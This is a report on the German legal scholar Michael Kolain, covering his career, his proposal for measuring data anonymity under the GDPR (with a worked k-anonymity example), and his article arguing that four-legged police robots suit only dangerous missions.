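# Michael Kolain: career and writings on technology law

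## Career: from research in Speyer to the German parliament

Michael Kolain is a German legal scholar who works on the law of digital technology. He has written about data protection, police robots and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). He did research for several years at the German Research Institute for Public Administration (FÖV) in Speyer, where he coordinated a programme on the digital state. In October 2022 he became an adviser on digital policy in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. He also sits on the executive board of the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association for research and debate on the subject. *Michael Kolain*, an undated profile page on the RAILS website, lists most of these posts, and the institute's annual reports give some of the dates.

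Two European Union laws come up repeatedly in his work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, governs what companies and public authorities may do with personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. They need a legal ground to process such data, such as consent, a contract or a statute, and people have the right to see their data and have it corrected or deleted. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk.

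The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which bind everyone in the EU directly, but they still leave national lawmakers a good deal to do. The GDPR has around four dozen clauses that let member states write their own rules, above all for the public sector. The researchers in Speyer thought it was in parts closer to a directive, which each state has to carry out through its own legislation. The AI Act also needs a German statute. On 23 March 2026 the Bundestag's committee for digital affairs heard experts on the government's bill, among them Robert Kilian of the German AI industry association, who set out the industry's view in a written statement (Kilian, 2026). Kolain's two main employers, a research institute for public administration and a parliamentary group, both work on how European law is applied nationally.

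### Legal training

The earliest dated record of Kolain at the FÖV is a staff list from December 2016, printed in the institute's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017). He appears there as "Assessor Michael Kolain", a title German lawyers may use after passing the second of two state examinations. That examination follows a practical traineeship of about two years and qualifies them to become judges. Kolain had therefore finished the full German legal training by the end of 2016.

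He does not seem to have had a doctorate at that point. In the same list, colleagues with doctorates have "Dr." before their names, but Kolain has no such title there or in the following year's list. The RAILS profile also gives no title for him, although it includes Martini's academic titles in full. This is a little unusual at the FÖV, which offers all its research associates the chance to take a doctorate alongside their projects, and most accept. There is no public record of where Kolain studied, when he sat his examinations or whether he ever began a thesis.

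### The institute and its programme on the digital state

The FÖV studies how the state works and how it is changing. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate set it up in 1976 as the successor to an older research institute at the Speyer college for administrative sciences. The federal government and the states fund it jointly, and both send representatives to its administrative board. Another board, of senior people from ministries, courts, cities and other bodies, keeps the researchers in touch with daily practice and has some influence on what they study. The FÖV's *Jahresbericht 2018* (2018) records that this board suggested adding the legal position of parliaments to a project on how much room the GDPR leaves to national law, and that the researchers did so.

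This closeness to government matters when reading Kolain's work from those years. The institute's motto is research "about and for" public administration, and its legal studies usually end with advice to a legislator or an authority. Its scholars have good access to the people who draft the rules, but those people also help fund the research and sit on the boards. The FÖV is therefore not an outside critic of the state, whatever its individual researchers conclude.

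Since a reorganisation in 2015, the institute has grouped its research into programme areas. Mario Martini, a law professor, headed "Transformation of the State in Times of Digitalisation", whose first term ran from 2016 to 2018. Its projects all concerned how digital technology will change what the state does, particularly its administration, and how the state can use that technology without endangering the rule of law and the protection of the individual. Topics included tax assessments that a computer issues with no official involved, electronic identity cards, traffic data in networked cities and leadership in public offices.

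### Working with Martini

Martini's researchers worked in small teams, typically a professor and one to three associates. Two projects list Kolain alongside Martini and David Nink, another lawyer on the staff.

One of them, on the control of algorithms, was planned to run from January 2016 to December 2018. The team held that algorithms are never free of values, because they carry the ethical assumptions and aims of their programmers, which the people affected usually cannot see. The researchers asked what limits the constitution sets on automated systems, which methods of control would work and what kind of public body should apply them. They gave special attention to Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows a machine alone to make a decision about a person only if a contract requires it, a statute allows it or the person has agreed. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection paid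 for part of this research through a separate project on connected household devices, which Martini ran with two other associates.

The other project began in February 2016 and dealt with police and public-order law. Its premise was that the authorities' existing powers date from before the internet. When investigators want to use a new digital method, lawyers have to stretch an old power to fit it, and the courts end up deciding questions that belong to parliament. Martini, Kolain and Nink wanted to draft clear statutory powers for such methods and assess whether new equipment, such as body cameras, was constitutional. Kolain later applied a similar test to four-legged police robots and continued to publish with Martini on automated decisions.

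Kolain had joined by December 2016, but the project dates do not show exactly when he arrived, because a project can start before all its members have been hired. It is also unclear what he contributed to the programme's largest early product, a 530-page legal opinion on the room that the GDPR leaves to national law. Martini wrote it with Jürgen Kühling, a law professor in Regensburg, in close contact with the Federal Ministry of the Interior, and the FÖV meant it as a guide for the coming German legislation. The institute thanks the associates of the programme area as a group for their support. It names Martini, Nink and two others, but not Kolain, for the research project behind the opinion.

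He later became the programme area's scientific coordinator ("scientific" in the German sense, which covers all scholarship). The coordinator worked alongside the head of the area, and the FÖV invited readers of its annual reports to contact either of them with questions. The job was evidently not purely administrative. Nadja Braun Binder, the coordinator at the end of 2016, was also studying fully automated administrative procedures with the institute's director, Jan Ziekow. After she left, Nink shared the role with Michael Wenzel, and both also did research. Since the 2018 report still names those two, Kolain most likely took over in 2018 or later.

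His time in Speyer had ended by October 2022, when the parliamentary job began. Martini has also changed affiliation, and RAILS now lists him at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. The FÖV has continued its work on AI law, and the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) listed one of its researchers, Jonas Botta, as an expert for the March hearing on the AI Act bill.

### Blockchain, standards and consulting

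RAILS lists three further activities, without dates, from before he moved to parliament. Two concern blockchain, a technique for keeping identical copies of a shared record on many computers so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. Kolain belonged to the expert panel of the European Blockchain Observatory and Forum, which the European Commission launched in 2018 to follow the technology and bring together people who work on it. Blockchain poses an obvious difficulty for data protection lawyers because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted in many situations, while a blockchain is built to make deletion very hard.

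He also represented consumers in the standardisation of blockchain at the German standards body DIN, its European counterpart CEN and the international organisation ISO. These bodies write technical standards in committees, and the companies that will sell the products tend to have the most staff to send. Consumer representatives speak for the people who will use the products. Standards are usually voluntary, but they can have legal effect. Under the AI Act, for example, the authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the law's requirements to the extent that it follows the relevant harmonised European standards. His committee work gave him experience of a part of technology regulation that most legal scholars know only from the finished text.

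The third activity was consulting. Kolain worked as an independent expert for several clients, of which RAILS names one, the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab.

### Adviser in the Bundestag

RAILS dates his move to parliament to October 2022 but does not mention a party. The announcement of a podcast interview, AI, Government, and the Future's *How the EU's New AI Act Can Change Everything for Tech Companies* (2023), introduces him as adviser for digital policy to the parliamentary group of Alliance 90/The Greens. The episode came out on 8 November 2023, so he held the post at least until then.

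A parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) is the organisation of one party's members in the Bundestag, and it employs its own specialists. These advisers brief the members, follow bills through the committees, and prepare motions and amendments, but they cannot vote. Their work appears under the name of the group or a member, and outsiders can rarely tell who wrote which sentence. The Green group's positions on AI are therefore poor evidence of Kolain's own views, and his signed articles and interviews are much better evidence.

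The timing suited his interests because in late 2022 the Greens were governing with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, and the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. They reached political agreement on it in December 2023. The Bundestag has no vote on an EU regulation, but it can give the government its opinion, and a governing party can also work through the ministries that represent Germany in Brussels. It is unclear how much Kolain personally affected the German position. The podcast's publisher calls him "essential" to the design of digital policy in the Bundestag, but this is promotional language and comes with no example of a rule he changed.

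The Greens moved from government into opposition after the election of February 2025. Rebecca Lenhard entered the Bundestag in March 2025 and, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Rebecca Lenhard*, is now the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion's spokesperson for digital policy and chairs its working group on digital affairs and state modernisation. It is unclear whether Kolain stayed on as an adviser. An undated RAILS page describes the job in the present tense, but no dated source shows where he works in 2026.

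### RAILS

Eight people, most of them law professors, founded RAILS in August 2017, with its seat in Hanover. Kolain was not one of them. He was on the executive board by November 2023, but the date he joined it is unknown. The society aims to find out where robots and AI need new legal rules and to make concrete proposals for them. Its *Who we are* commits it to a legal framework that makes technical development easier while preventing discrimination and protecting democratic principles.

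RAILS is a professional and academic forum with ties to business practice rather than a campaign group for digital rights. Its trustees advise the society and monitor the quality of its projects. Martini is one of them, so he and Kolain still have an institutional link. Another is Jan Philipp Albrecht of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Greens, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the GDPR when he was a member. A separate advisory board, meant to bring in problems from practice, is made up of the large commercial law firms Hengeler Mueller, Taylor Wessing and Baker McKenzie.

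Kolain is also joint editor-in-chief of the society's blog with Martin Ebers, president and co-founder of RAILS and professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Under the editorial rules in RAILS's *About*, contributions should be 1,000 to 1,500 words long, explain their basic terms in simple language and have no footnotes. The editors may suggest cuts and polish the style, but they leave the content to the author, so an article gives its author's opinion, not necessarily Kolain's. People from outside the society may also contribute.

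## When is data anonymous? His proposal for measuring it

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If a hospital alters its records so thoroughly that nobody can tell whose they are, the GDPR no longer stops it from publishing them, selling them or keeping them forever, and the patients lose their right to have them deleted. Yet the regulation provides no way to measure whether data is anonymous. It has no minimum number of people, no maximum risk of re-identification and no list of details to remove. American health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, knew of no European equivalent when they wrote their review, *Anonymization Procedures for Tabular Data* (2023).

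The GDPR provides a test in Recital 26 of its preamble. Data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". One such means is singling a person out from a group, even without learning a name. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available. A purely theoretical possibility of identification does not make data personal.

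In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), tried to make this more practical by naming three risks. An attacker might single out one person's record, link records about the same person across data sets, or infer something about a person from the data. Even these leave room for dispute. For example, Aufschläger and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which third-party data a publisher must consider when checking for links.

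### The proposed tool

In *Anonymity Assessment*, published in the *Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal*, Kolain, Grafenauer and Ebers (2022) proposed what their subtitle calls "a universal tool for measuring anonymity". The tool is meant to apply the GDPR's standard, with a particular focus on smart robots. Ebers co-edits the RAILS blog with Kolain, and Christian Grafenauer develops methods for assessing anonymity. The FÖV's catalogue entry has no abstract and does not show how the tool reaches its result, who should apply it or which author contributed what.

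The title makes two ambitious claims. "Measuring" implies that anonymity is a matter of degree. But the law has only two categories, personal and anonymous, so any measure needs a cut-off point before it can give a legal answer. "Universal" suggests that one tool can handle very different data, from a table of patients to machine recordings.

A commercial service gives some idea of how Grafenauer approaches the task. TechGDPR's *Anonymity Assessment*, which the consultancy says it based on his methodology, has four steps:

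1. The assessor identifies the legal ground for anonymising the data, since the data is still personal at that point, and checks that the people concerned have received the required information.
2. The assessor describes the procedure, including which identifiers to remove and whether to blur, randomise or replace the remaining values.
3. The assessor constructs a realistic attacker, tests the procedure against that attacker and strengthens it until the remaining risk is low enough, while trying to keep the data useful.
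4. The assessor records the result, sets rules for sharing the data and fixes a date for a new assessment, because attacks improve.

TechGDPR credits the method to Grafenauer alone and publishes no score, so its service may differ considerably from what the three authors proposed.

Tools of this kind are hard to apply to robots. A patient table may have five or ten columns, but a robot moving through a home, or a police robot in a public place, can collect images, voices and positions every second. The more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and the more information an operator has to destroy to hide the person in it. Aufschläger and colleagues restrict their review to tables for this reason and note that streaming data may need different methods.

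### k-anonymity and a worked example

The best-known measure for tables is k-anonymity. It uses quasi-identifiers, which are details such as age, sex and postcode that do not identify anyone alone but may do so in combination. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records, so k is the size of the smallest group of matching records.

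The following example was invented for this report. A clinic wants to publish the records of six patients without their names. Their ages and postcodes are 31 in 67346, 34 in 67354, 38 in 67346, 71 in 67346, 75 in 67354 and 78 in 67373. Every combination occurs once, so k is 1, and a neighbour who knows a patient's age and address can find the record. The clinic therefore replaces exact ages with decades and hides the last two digits of the postcode.

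| Age | Postcode | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 673xx | Asthma |
| 30–39 | 673xx | Diabetes |
| 30–39 | 673xx | Depression |
| 70–79 | 673xx | Dementia |
| 70–79 | 673xx | Dementia |
| 70–79 | 673xx | Dementia |

Now every combination occurs three times, so k is 3. A neighbour who looks for the 34-year-old finds three records with three different conditions and has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one. The neighbour also finds three records for the 75-year-old, but all three list dementia, so the table reveals this patient's diagnosis even though it passes the test for k = 3. Computer scientists call this a homogeneity attack.

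The value of k also depends on which columns the analyst treats as quasi-identifiers. If the table had a column for sex, only one of the three older patients was a man, and a neighbour would know his sex, he would be alone in his group and k would fall back to 1. Aufschläger and colleagues describe a more systematic way to choose the quasi-identifiers. The analyst rates each detail from 1 to 3 on how constant it is for a person, how easily outsiders can get it and how well it tells people apart. A date of birth rates high on constancy because it does not change, while blood pressure rates low. The ratings are still judgements, so two careful analysts could get different values of k for the same table.

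### Better measures and the problem of the threshold

Researchers have added further measures to repair this weakness, including l-diversity, which requires at least l different sensitive values in each group. The younger group in the example has three and the older group only one, so the table fails for any l above 1. The clinic could merge the two groups, which would give k = 6 and l = 4. But every patient's age would then read 30–79, so a researcher could no longer see that dementia occurs only among the older patients. Different values can also be too similar to protect patients. If the three patients in a group have different cancers, a neighbour who knows someone is in that group still learns that the person has cancer.

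Another measure, t-closeness, compares each condition's share of a group with its share of the whole table. In the simplest version, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, and a smaller distance means better protection. Everyone in the older group has dementia, compared with half of the people in the table. The other three conditions are absent from the group, but each makes up a sixth of the table. The distance is therefore ½ × (½ + 3 × ⅙) = 0.5.

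The Working Party considered a k of 10 or less insufficient but recommended no value for l or t. According to Aufschläger and colleagues, LEOSS, a study of COVID-19 patients, used k = 11 and t = 0.5. If each group in the clinic's table had eleven people instead of three, and all the older people had dementia, the table would meet both thresholds and still reveal eleven diagnoses. The LEOSS researchers designed their procedure for one data set with 16 attributes, but the example shows that a threshold from one data set can fail badly on another. This is a problem for any universal tool that relies on fixed numbers. Aufschläger and colleagues likewise conclude that such values are not generally applicable and that the law prescribes none.

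AnoMed's *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification* goes further and states that "No objective method exists to assess anonymity". The research project holds that one can only try out attacks. A successful attack proves that the data was not anonymous, but if an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. On this view a precise score would be misleading, because readers could take it for a property of the data when it reflects the attacks that somebody thought of.

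That seems right as a warning against false precision, but measurement can still be useful. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a tool for anonymising data, measures how often an attacker can make a prediction about someone and how likely that prediction is to be correct. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to a data protection authority or officer, who can consider how valuable the data would be to an attacker. This separates the measurement from the legal decision and fits Recital 26, which also includes cost as a factor. However, the measurement covers only known attacks.

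Inference poses a further difficulty. If a study finds that most heavy smokers over 70 have damaged lungs, a reader can make a good guess about such a smoker who never took part. Nobody would want to call the study's results personal data about that smoker. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) therefore argues for comparing an attacker's success with a baseline, and finds some support in the Working Party's opinion. A fair score should count only what the data release adds to such general knowledge, and someone has to choose the baseline.

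### Anonymous for whom?

A more basic objection to scoring a data set is that the same table, with the same k, may be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court of Justice of the EU considered the IP addresses that German federal websites kept in their log files. The websites' operators could not connect an address to a name, but the visitors' internet providers could. After a cyberattack, an operator could ask the authorities to obtain the name from the provider. Because the operator had this legal means of identifying visitors, the addresses could be personal data for the operator too. Means that were illegal or required disproportionate effort would not have counted.

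The Court applied similar reasoning to vehicle identification numbers in *Scania* (2023). Such a number is personal data for an independent repairer who can reasonably link it to the vehicle's owner, and indirectly also for the manufacturer who passes it on. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, explains both cases with two conditions for identifiability. The data must distinguish one person from others, and the extra information needed to identify that person must be available to a relevant party. k-anonymity deals with the first condition, but the second depends on contracts, laws and personal acquaintance, which are not in the table.

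The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) shows that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It passed some of them to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told people about this recipient. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the SRB replied that this duty depended on whether the firm could identify anyone. The Court disagreed, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and the SRB knew who they were at that time. The SRB therefore had to name the recipient, even if the comments were anonymous to the firm.

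So the same comments can be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient, and the specific legal duty determines whose perspective counts. A tool like the one Kolain and his co-authors proposed in 2022 can handle this only if it takes the holder of the data as an input and gives a separate result for each holder. That is possible in principle, but it means that any statement about a data set's anonymity must specify the holder.

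The EDPB's guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, update the Working Party's 2014 opinion. In one example, a hospital sends records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Because the institute decides how to use them, the assessor should consider what the institute can find out. If a retailer instead hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the retailer's knowledge counts for both. The records are then personal data for the agency too, since companies could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

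For the technical part, the EDPB restates the three risks as criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous. If it fails one, the assessor has to analyse it further and may still find it anonymous. The organisation can choose between two approaches. The contextual approach considers what each relevant party can do, and fully reflects the law. The simplified approach ignores differences between parties. It is more convenient and gives more confidence in a finding of anonymity, but it may treat data as personal even when it is legally anonymous for some holders.

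A universal measure would probably fit the law best as part of the simplified approach. A score that ignores who holds the data can work as a cautious first check, but data that fails may still be anonymous and needs a contextual analysis. The EDPB has endorsed a uniform, step-by-step assessment close to what the title of the 2022 article calls for, but its steps lead to a pass or to more analysis rather than to a point on a scale.

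Organisations have good reason to want a procedure of this kind, because a documented assessment is much easier to defend than a bare assurance when authorities examine their anonymisation. Stalla-Bourdillon emphasises the burden of proof in such examinations. She also finds that the Court has concentrated on expected uses of data and paid little attention to unintended attackers, whom a good assessment can consider. The assessment has to be repeated, however. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes anonymisation as managing risk with continuing review, and the EDPB also recommends periodic reassessment.

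### Blockchain and the right to erasure

Kolain had already tried to turn data protection law into technical instructions. In *Privacy by BlockChain Design*, Wirth and Kolain (2018) presented a method for this at a workshop in Amsterdam in May 2018, about two weeks before the GDPR began to apply. Christian Wirth is a computer scientist who had worked on blockchain at IBM. *Interpreting GDPR Through the Blockchain Lens*, a blog post by the blockchain company Consensys, names the two as co-founders of a project with the same name as the paper.

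They wanted to translate legal requirements into "architectural blueprints" that show developers how to build a system that protects privacy from the start, as Article 25 of the GDPR requires. Such blueprints could later support the certificates and seals that Article 42 provides for. Their worked example was a blueprint for consent.

If people withdraw their consent and an organisation has no other legal ground for processing their data, it must delete the data, but blockchains are designed to prevent deletion. Wirth and Kolain do not offer a solution in their abstract. They write that further legal problems with blockchain must be resolved before full certification is possible.

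Developers often try to make erasure possible by keeping the personal data in an ordinary database and putting only a hash, a short code computed from the data, on the blockchain. When someone asks for erasure, the operator deletes the data, but the hash remains. This is enough only if the hash is anonymous. If it was computed from a date of birth alone, an attacker can hash all 36,500 or so dates in a century and see which one matches. If it was computed from a long document, guessing is hopeless, but anyone who kept a copy can still match it to the hash.

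## Police robots: his case for narrow use

In *K9 Police Robots* (2025), a 95-page article in the *UCLA Journal of Law & Technology*, Kolain and Carolin Kemper examine four-legged police robots that go on patrol or into dangerous buildings. "K9" is the American police abbreviation for dog units. Kolain and Kemper conclude that these robots currently suit only particularly dangerous missions, where they keep officers out of harm's way.

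Kemper is a lawyer at the FÖV who works on law, technology and security, according to Lawfare's *Carolin Kemper*. UW Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022) lists Kemper and Kolain, both still at the institute then, as speakers at We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy held in Seattle in September 2022. They most likely presented an early version of the article there. Abstracts were due by 7 March, so the research probably dates from Kolain's last year in Speyer or earlier. The article came out more than two years after he moved to parliament, and the FÖV lists it among its publications.

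### Spot and Vision 60

The article deals with two models. Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, is about the size of a German Shepherd and weighs 75 pounds (34 kg), according to the magazine Governing. It climbs stairs and opens doors. KHG's *Spot*, a data sheet from a German emergency service for nuclear sites, lists 11 cameras that the robot uses to navigate. The operator can turn and zoom one of them. Because Spot walks, it can cross ground that stops a tracked vehicle. Buyers can add microphones, thermal cameras and gas detectors, according to Undark (2023).

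The US Department of Homeland Security has bought Vision 60, a robot made by Ghost Robotics. It can carry various equipment, including a weapons system. In *Robotics for Safer Communities*, the company recommends it to the police for reconnaissance and hazardous materials, but also for monitoring crowds and supporting routine patrols. The company is therefore marketing it for much more than the dangerous missions Kolain and Kemper would accept.

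The two authors concede that the robots have a lot in common with older police equipment, especially surveillance technology. They object more to the comparison with a police dog. Unlike a dog, which can search a building and bite a suspect but records nothing, a canine robot collects data wherever it walks. It can replay an order or open a two-way audio link so that an officer far away can question someone. The officer can steer it by remote control or let it follow a preset route, and some models can carry a gun or pepper spray.

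A robot that follows a preset route has only modest autonomy, because it controls its own steps while a person chooses where it goes. The US Secret Service used Spot this way around Donald Trump's Florida resort in November 2024, according to a BBC report quoted in Robophilosophy's *Trump is Guarded by Spot*. Those robots were unarmed, and each had a sign on its legs telling passers-by not to pet it.

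### Citizen-robot-state interaction

Kolain and Kemper use the term "citizen-robot-state interaction" for an encounter in which the state deals with a citizen through a robot. The concept combines human-robot interaction research, which studies how people perceive and respond to machines, with law and ethics, which set the conditions under which the state may exercise power over people. Kolain and Kemper argue that the legitimacy of police action depends on how officers use the robot to mediate the encounter.

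The research matters because people do not treat robots quite like other equipment. Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, discusses this in *Policing Police Robots* (2016), using three features of robots that another legal scholar, Ryan Calo, identified. Robots act physically on the world, they may behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and people tend to respond to them as if they were partly alive. The last feature is presumably why the Secret Service thought its sign necessary. A person who meets a police robot may fear it or trust it too much. If the robot plays an order to stop, that person also needs to know whether an officer is watching and can hear a reply.

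As with any police action, officers using a robot need a legal power to restrict someone's rights, and the restriction has to be proportionate to its purpose. The person affected must be able to find out who acted, complain and go to court. A robot makes this harder because several people may share responsibility for what it does. One officer may have planned its route, another may be speaking through its loudspeaker, and a software fault may have made it block someone's way. Kolain and Kemper therefore want police departments and lawmakers to check, before any deployment, what the robot is for, which rights it affects and whether somebody is fully accountable and liable. They also warn the police against simply buying models developed for soldiers or factories.

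Patrols, one of the uses the article covers, show how the concept works in practice. Suppose a robot follows a preset route across a city square. It films everyone there, although the police suspect none of them. An officer at a distant control desk sees a woman sitting on steps and tells her through the loudspeaker to move on. She cannot see a face or a badge, and she may not know whether she is hearing a person or a recording. She may leave because the machine unnerves her, whether or not she accepts the order. If the order was unlawful, she has to find out who gave it before she can complain. The robot has added little to police safety, since an officer could have patrolled the square without danger.

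The same machine causes few problems and brings a large benefit in a burned building that may collapse. There may be nobody inside for it to film or order about, and an officer who went in could die. The concept therefore supports the paper's narrow conclusion with a reason beyond general unease about robots.

### The Law Enforcement Directive

The GDPR does not apply when the police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead, through national law. Kolain and Kemper begin their legal analysis with surveillance and pay special attention to these rules. Like the GDPR, the rules cover only personal data, so they clearly apply to film of recognisable faces in a square, but footage of an empty ruin raises few questions under them.

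Under the directive, processing must be necessary for a police task and based on a law that specifies at least the objectives, the data and the purposes. The police may collect data only for specific purposes, may not collect too much, and may keep it no longer than they need it. As far as possible, they must also distinguish suspects from victims, witnesses and other people. A patrolling camera fits these rules poorly because it records first and can sort people only afterwards, if at all.

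Facial recognition would add biometric data, which the police may process to identify people only where strictly necessary. The AI Act sets further limits.

Recordings also tend to be put to new uses. The directive allows the police to reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law permits it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. In *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, his opinion on a Berlin police bill, Botta assesses the training and testing of AI systems against these rules on reuse. The question is just as relevant to robots, since their hours of street footage would be attractive training material.

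The directive does require an impact assessment before the police start any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly with new technology. The police must also keep logs that show, for example, when someone consulted or disclosed data, but these need not show who steered the robot towards the woman on the steps or who spoke to her. The directive also does not settle whether a robot may block a person's path, give orders or use force, so national police law has to.

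Kolain and Kemper think the law does not currently deal with the risks adequately. For some deployments, a police force could reasonably argue that a robot is just another means of exercising its existing powers to film, give orders and use force, but that argument is weaker for patrols. German police laws typically allow cameras in public places where crime has been frequent and more is likely, but a walking robot carries its camera into other streets too. German law also treats brief filming as significant. In December 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that automatic number plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver checked, even if the plate produces no match and the police delete it at once.

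Kolain relied on much the same argument in his earlier project on police law in Speyer, but a robot can also talk to people and get in their way.

American law has a related gap. Officers there may frisk people for weapons or use force to protect themselves, but a robot does not have to fear for its life, as *Governing* points out in an article on proposed rules for police robots. It is unclear how a rule based on danger to the officer applies when the officer is in a van three streets away. In *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari consider whether lawmakers could extend the rules on officers' conduct to robots.

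### Is danger the right limit?

Many police users would largely agree with the missions Kolain and Kemper accept. Police Magazine's *K-9s Go High Tech* (2024) presents the robots as a way to keep officers and police dogs out of unsafe places. American police increasingly use Spot in armed standoffs, hostage rescues and incidents with hazardous materials. Around 60 US departments have it, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, co-director says*.

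But emergencies of this kind are rare. University of Michigan STPP (2024), a report from the university's programme on science, technology and public policy, accepts that the robots may be useful in bomb scares and hostage situations, but concludes that these events do not justify buying expensive robots on a wide scale. Cost therefore supports narrow use, as the legal argument does, but a force that has paid for a robot it needs only twice a year will be tempted to find other uses for it.

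In *Robocops to the Rescue* (2025), Hamilton and Shackelford argue for wider use. They suggest reducing the number of face-to-face encounters with police because misconduct occurs in them. They think robots could make policing more objective, but they also warn of new opportunities for abuse and offer 25 recommendations for a model regulation. Their argument seriously challenges Kolain and Kemper because it finds benefits in everyday policing, where the citizen may be the one in danger. A traffic stop without an armed officer at the car window might well be safer for the driver, but a prejudiced officer can also choose whom to stop from behind a screen. There is little experience to settle the matter, since police robots worldwide are mostly pilot projects or specialised systems, according to the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026).

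Limiting robots to dangerous missions also leaves open what they may do on those missions. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five officers and then held off the police, who killed him with a pound of explosive attached to a bomb disposal robot. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The mission was very dangerous, and the robot kept officers out of harm's way. A rule based only on danger would have allowed the police to send the robot but would not have covered their use of the explosive.

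Patrick Lin, a technology ethicist quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year*, adds that lower risk to officers may make them use force more often. An officer who cannot be hurt has more time and less reason to shoot, but using force also carries less risk for the police. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors proposed letting robots use lethal force in certain circumstances, but reversed course after protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants to ban all weapons, including tear gas, on police robots, whether a person or a computer controls them. It argues that police tend to use technology beyond its original purpose. The ban would have applied in Dallas, which shows why a limit on the missions robots can perform needs a separate rule on weapons.

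### Joh and the Policing Project

Joh wrote her article in 2016, when most police robots were remotely controlled machines for bomb disposal. She wanted a regulatory agenda before sophisticated robots became cheap and widespread. Her questions include how much control humans should keep, how much force robots may use and whether they will deepen existing inequalities in policing. She concentrates on robots that can use force and leaves surveillance mostly aside, whereas Kolain and Kemper begin with surveillance. Most of their objections therefore apply even to an unarmed Spot on patrol, which is marginal to her subject.

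Kolain also doubts that requiring a human to approve a robot's decision to use force would be enough to ensure accountability. The approval means little if that person cannot understand how the machine reached its decision. This is less of a problem for today's remotely controlled Spot, but it would become more serious if software started to choose whom the robot approaches.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has gone furthest in turning such concerns into rules, setting out ten in *Accountability*. Regulation should state exactly what the police may use robots for, which data the robots may collect and how long the police may keep it. For each deployment, the police should record and disclose the kind of incident, what the robot did and how the incident ended. Human operators should decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, and a log should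 record their commands automatically. Only humans should hold conversations through a robot, and they should identify themselves and their agency at the start.

Under other proposed rules, outside officials would audit the police, and independent testers would check that robots are safe near people. Manufacturers would be able to disable a robot that an agency uses unlawfully. People harmed by a violation might get a right to sue, or an independent body could provide redress.

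These rules would help the woman in the square a good deal. She would learn the officer's name, the log would preserve the command, and she might be able to sue. The rules would do less for the other people the robot filmed. The Policing Project would generally have the police announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why, partly because robots at a protest or a place of worship may deter people from going there. It does not rule out patrols, but Kolain and Kemper do, at least for now, because even a well-documented patrol may be unnecessary.

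The disagreement is smaller than it seems. The Policing Project's first rule lets lawmakers restrict robots to emergencies, and Kolain and Kemper's conclusion is explicitly about current conditions. If a parliament created a clear power with full accountability, their objection to some patrols might weaken. The two sides still differ over the starting point. Kolain and Kemper would keep robots out of everyday policing until someone has justified each use, while the Policing Project would leave the choice to regulators and focus on keeping whatever they permit open to scrutiny.

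Los Angeles combines both approaches. According to Criminal Legal News' *Who Let Dogs Out*, its police may use Spot only in specific tactical situations, without weapons or facial recognition and not on routine patrol. The department must also report to the city council every quarter. Calo has similarly come to accept robots in situations that the police have specified in writing in advance. CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, which gives American police forces practical guidance, recommends working out the purpose and scenarios with the community.

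Written limits also last longer than public anger. New York's police suspended their use of Spot in 2021 after a backlash over its cost and role in surveillance. They later resumed the programme and bought two of the robots, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

### Spot in the German police

The known German deployments fit Kolain and Kemper's case for narrow use fairly well. North Rhine-Westphalia has acquired two Spots as part of the work of the state police's Innovation Lab in Duisburg, for which the state parliament initially provided 4.3 million euros, according to Polizei NRW. Spot's first mission followed a major fire in a residential building in Essen. In a photo caption, Polizei Aachen called it "a complete success". That is the police's own assessment, but the mission was the kind Kolain and Kemper have in mind, and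 their article mentions a German robot exploring a burned building in danger of collapse.

Baden-Württemberg has also bought a Spot, with an arm for opening doors. The news site Ananova reports that an officer controls it with a tablet, and that the state's interior minister wanted it for places too dangerous or inaccessible for people. The robot can also scan crime scenes. Some of that work may be useful but not particularly dangerous, and a strict reading of the two authors' conclusion would exclude it.

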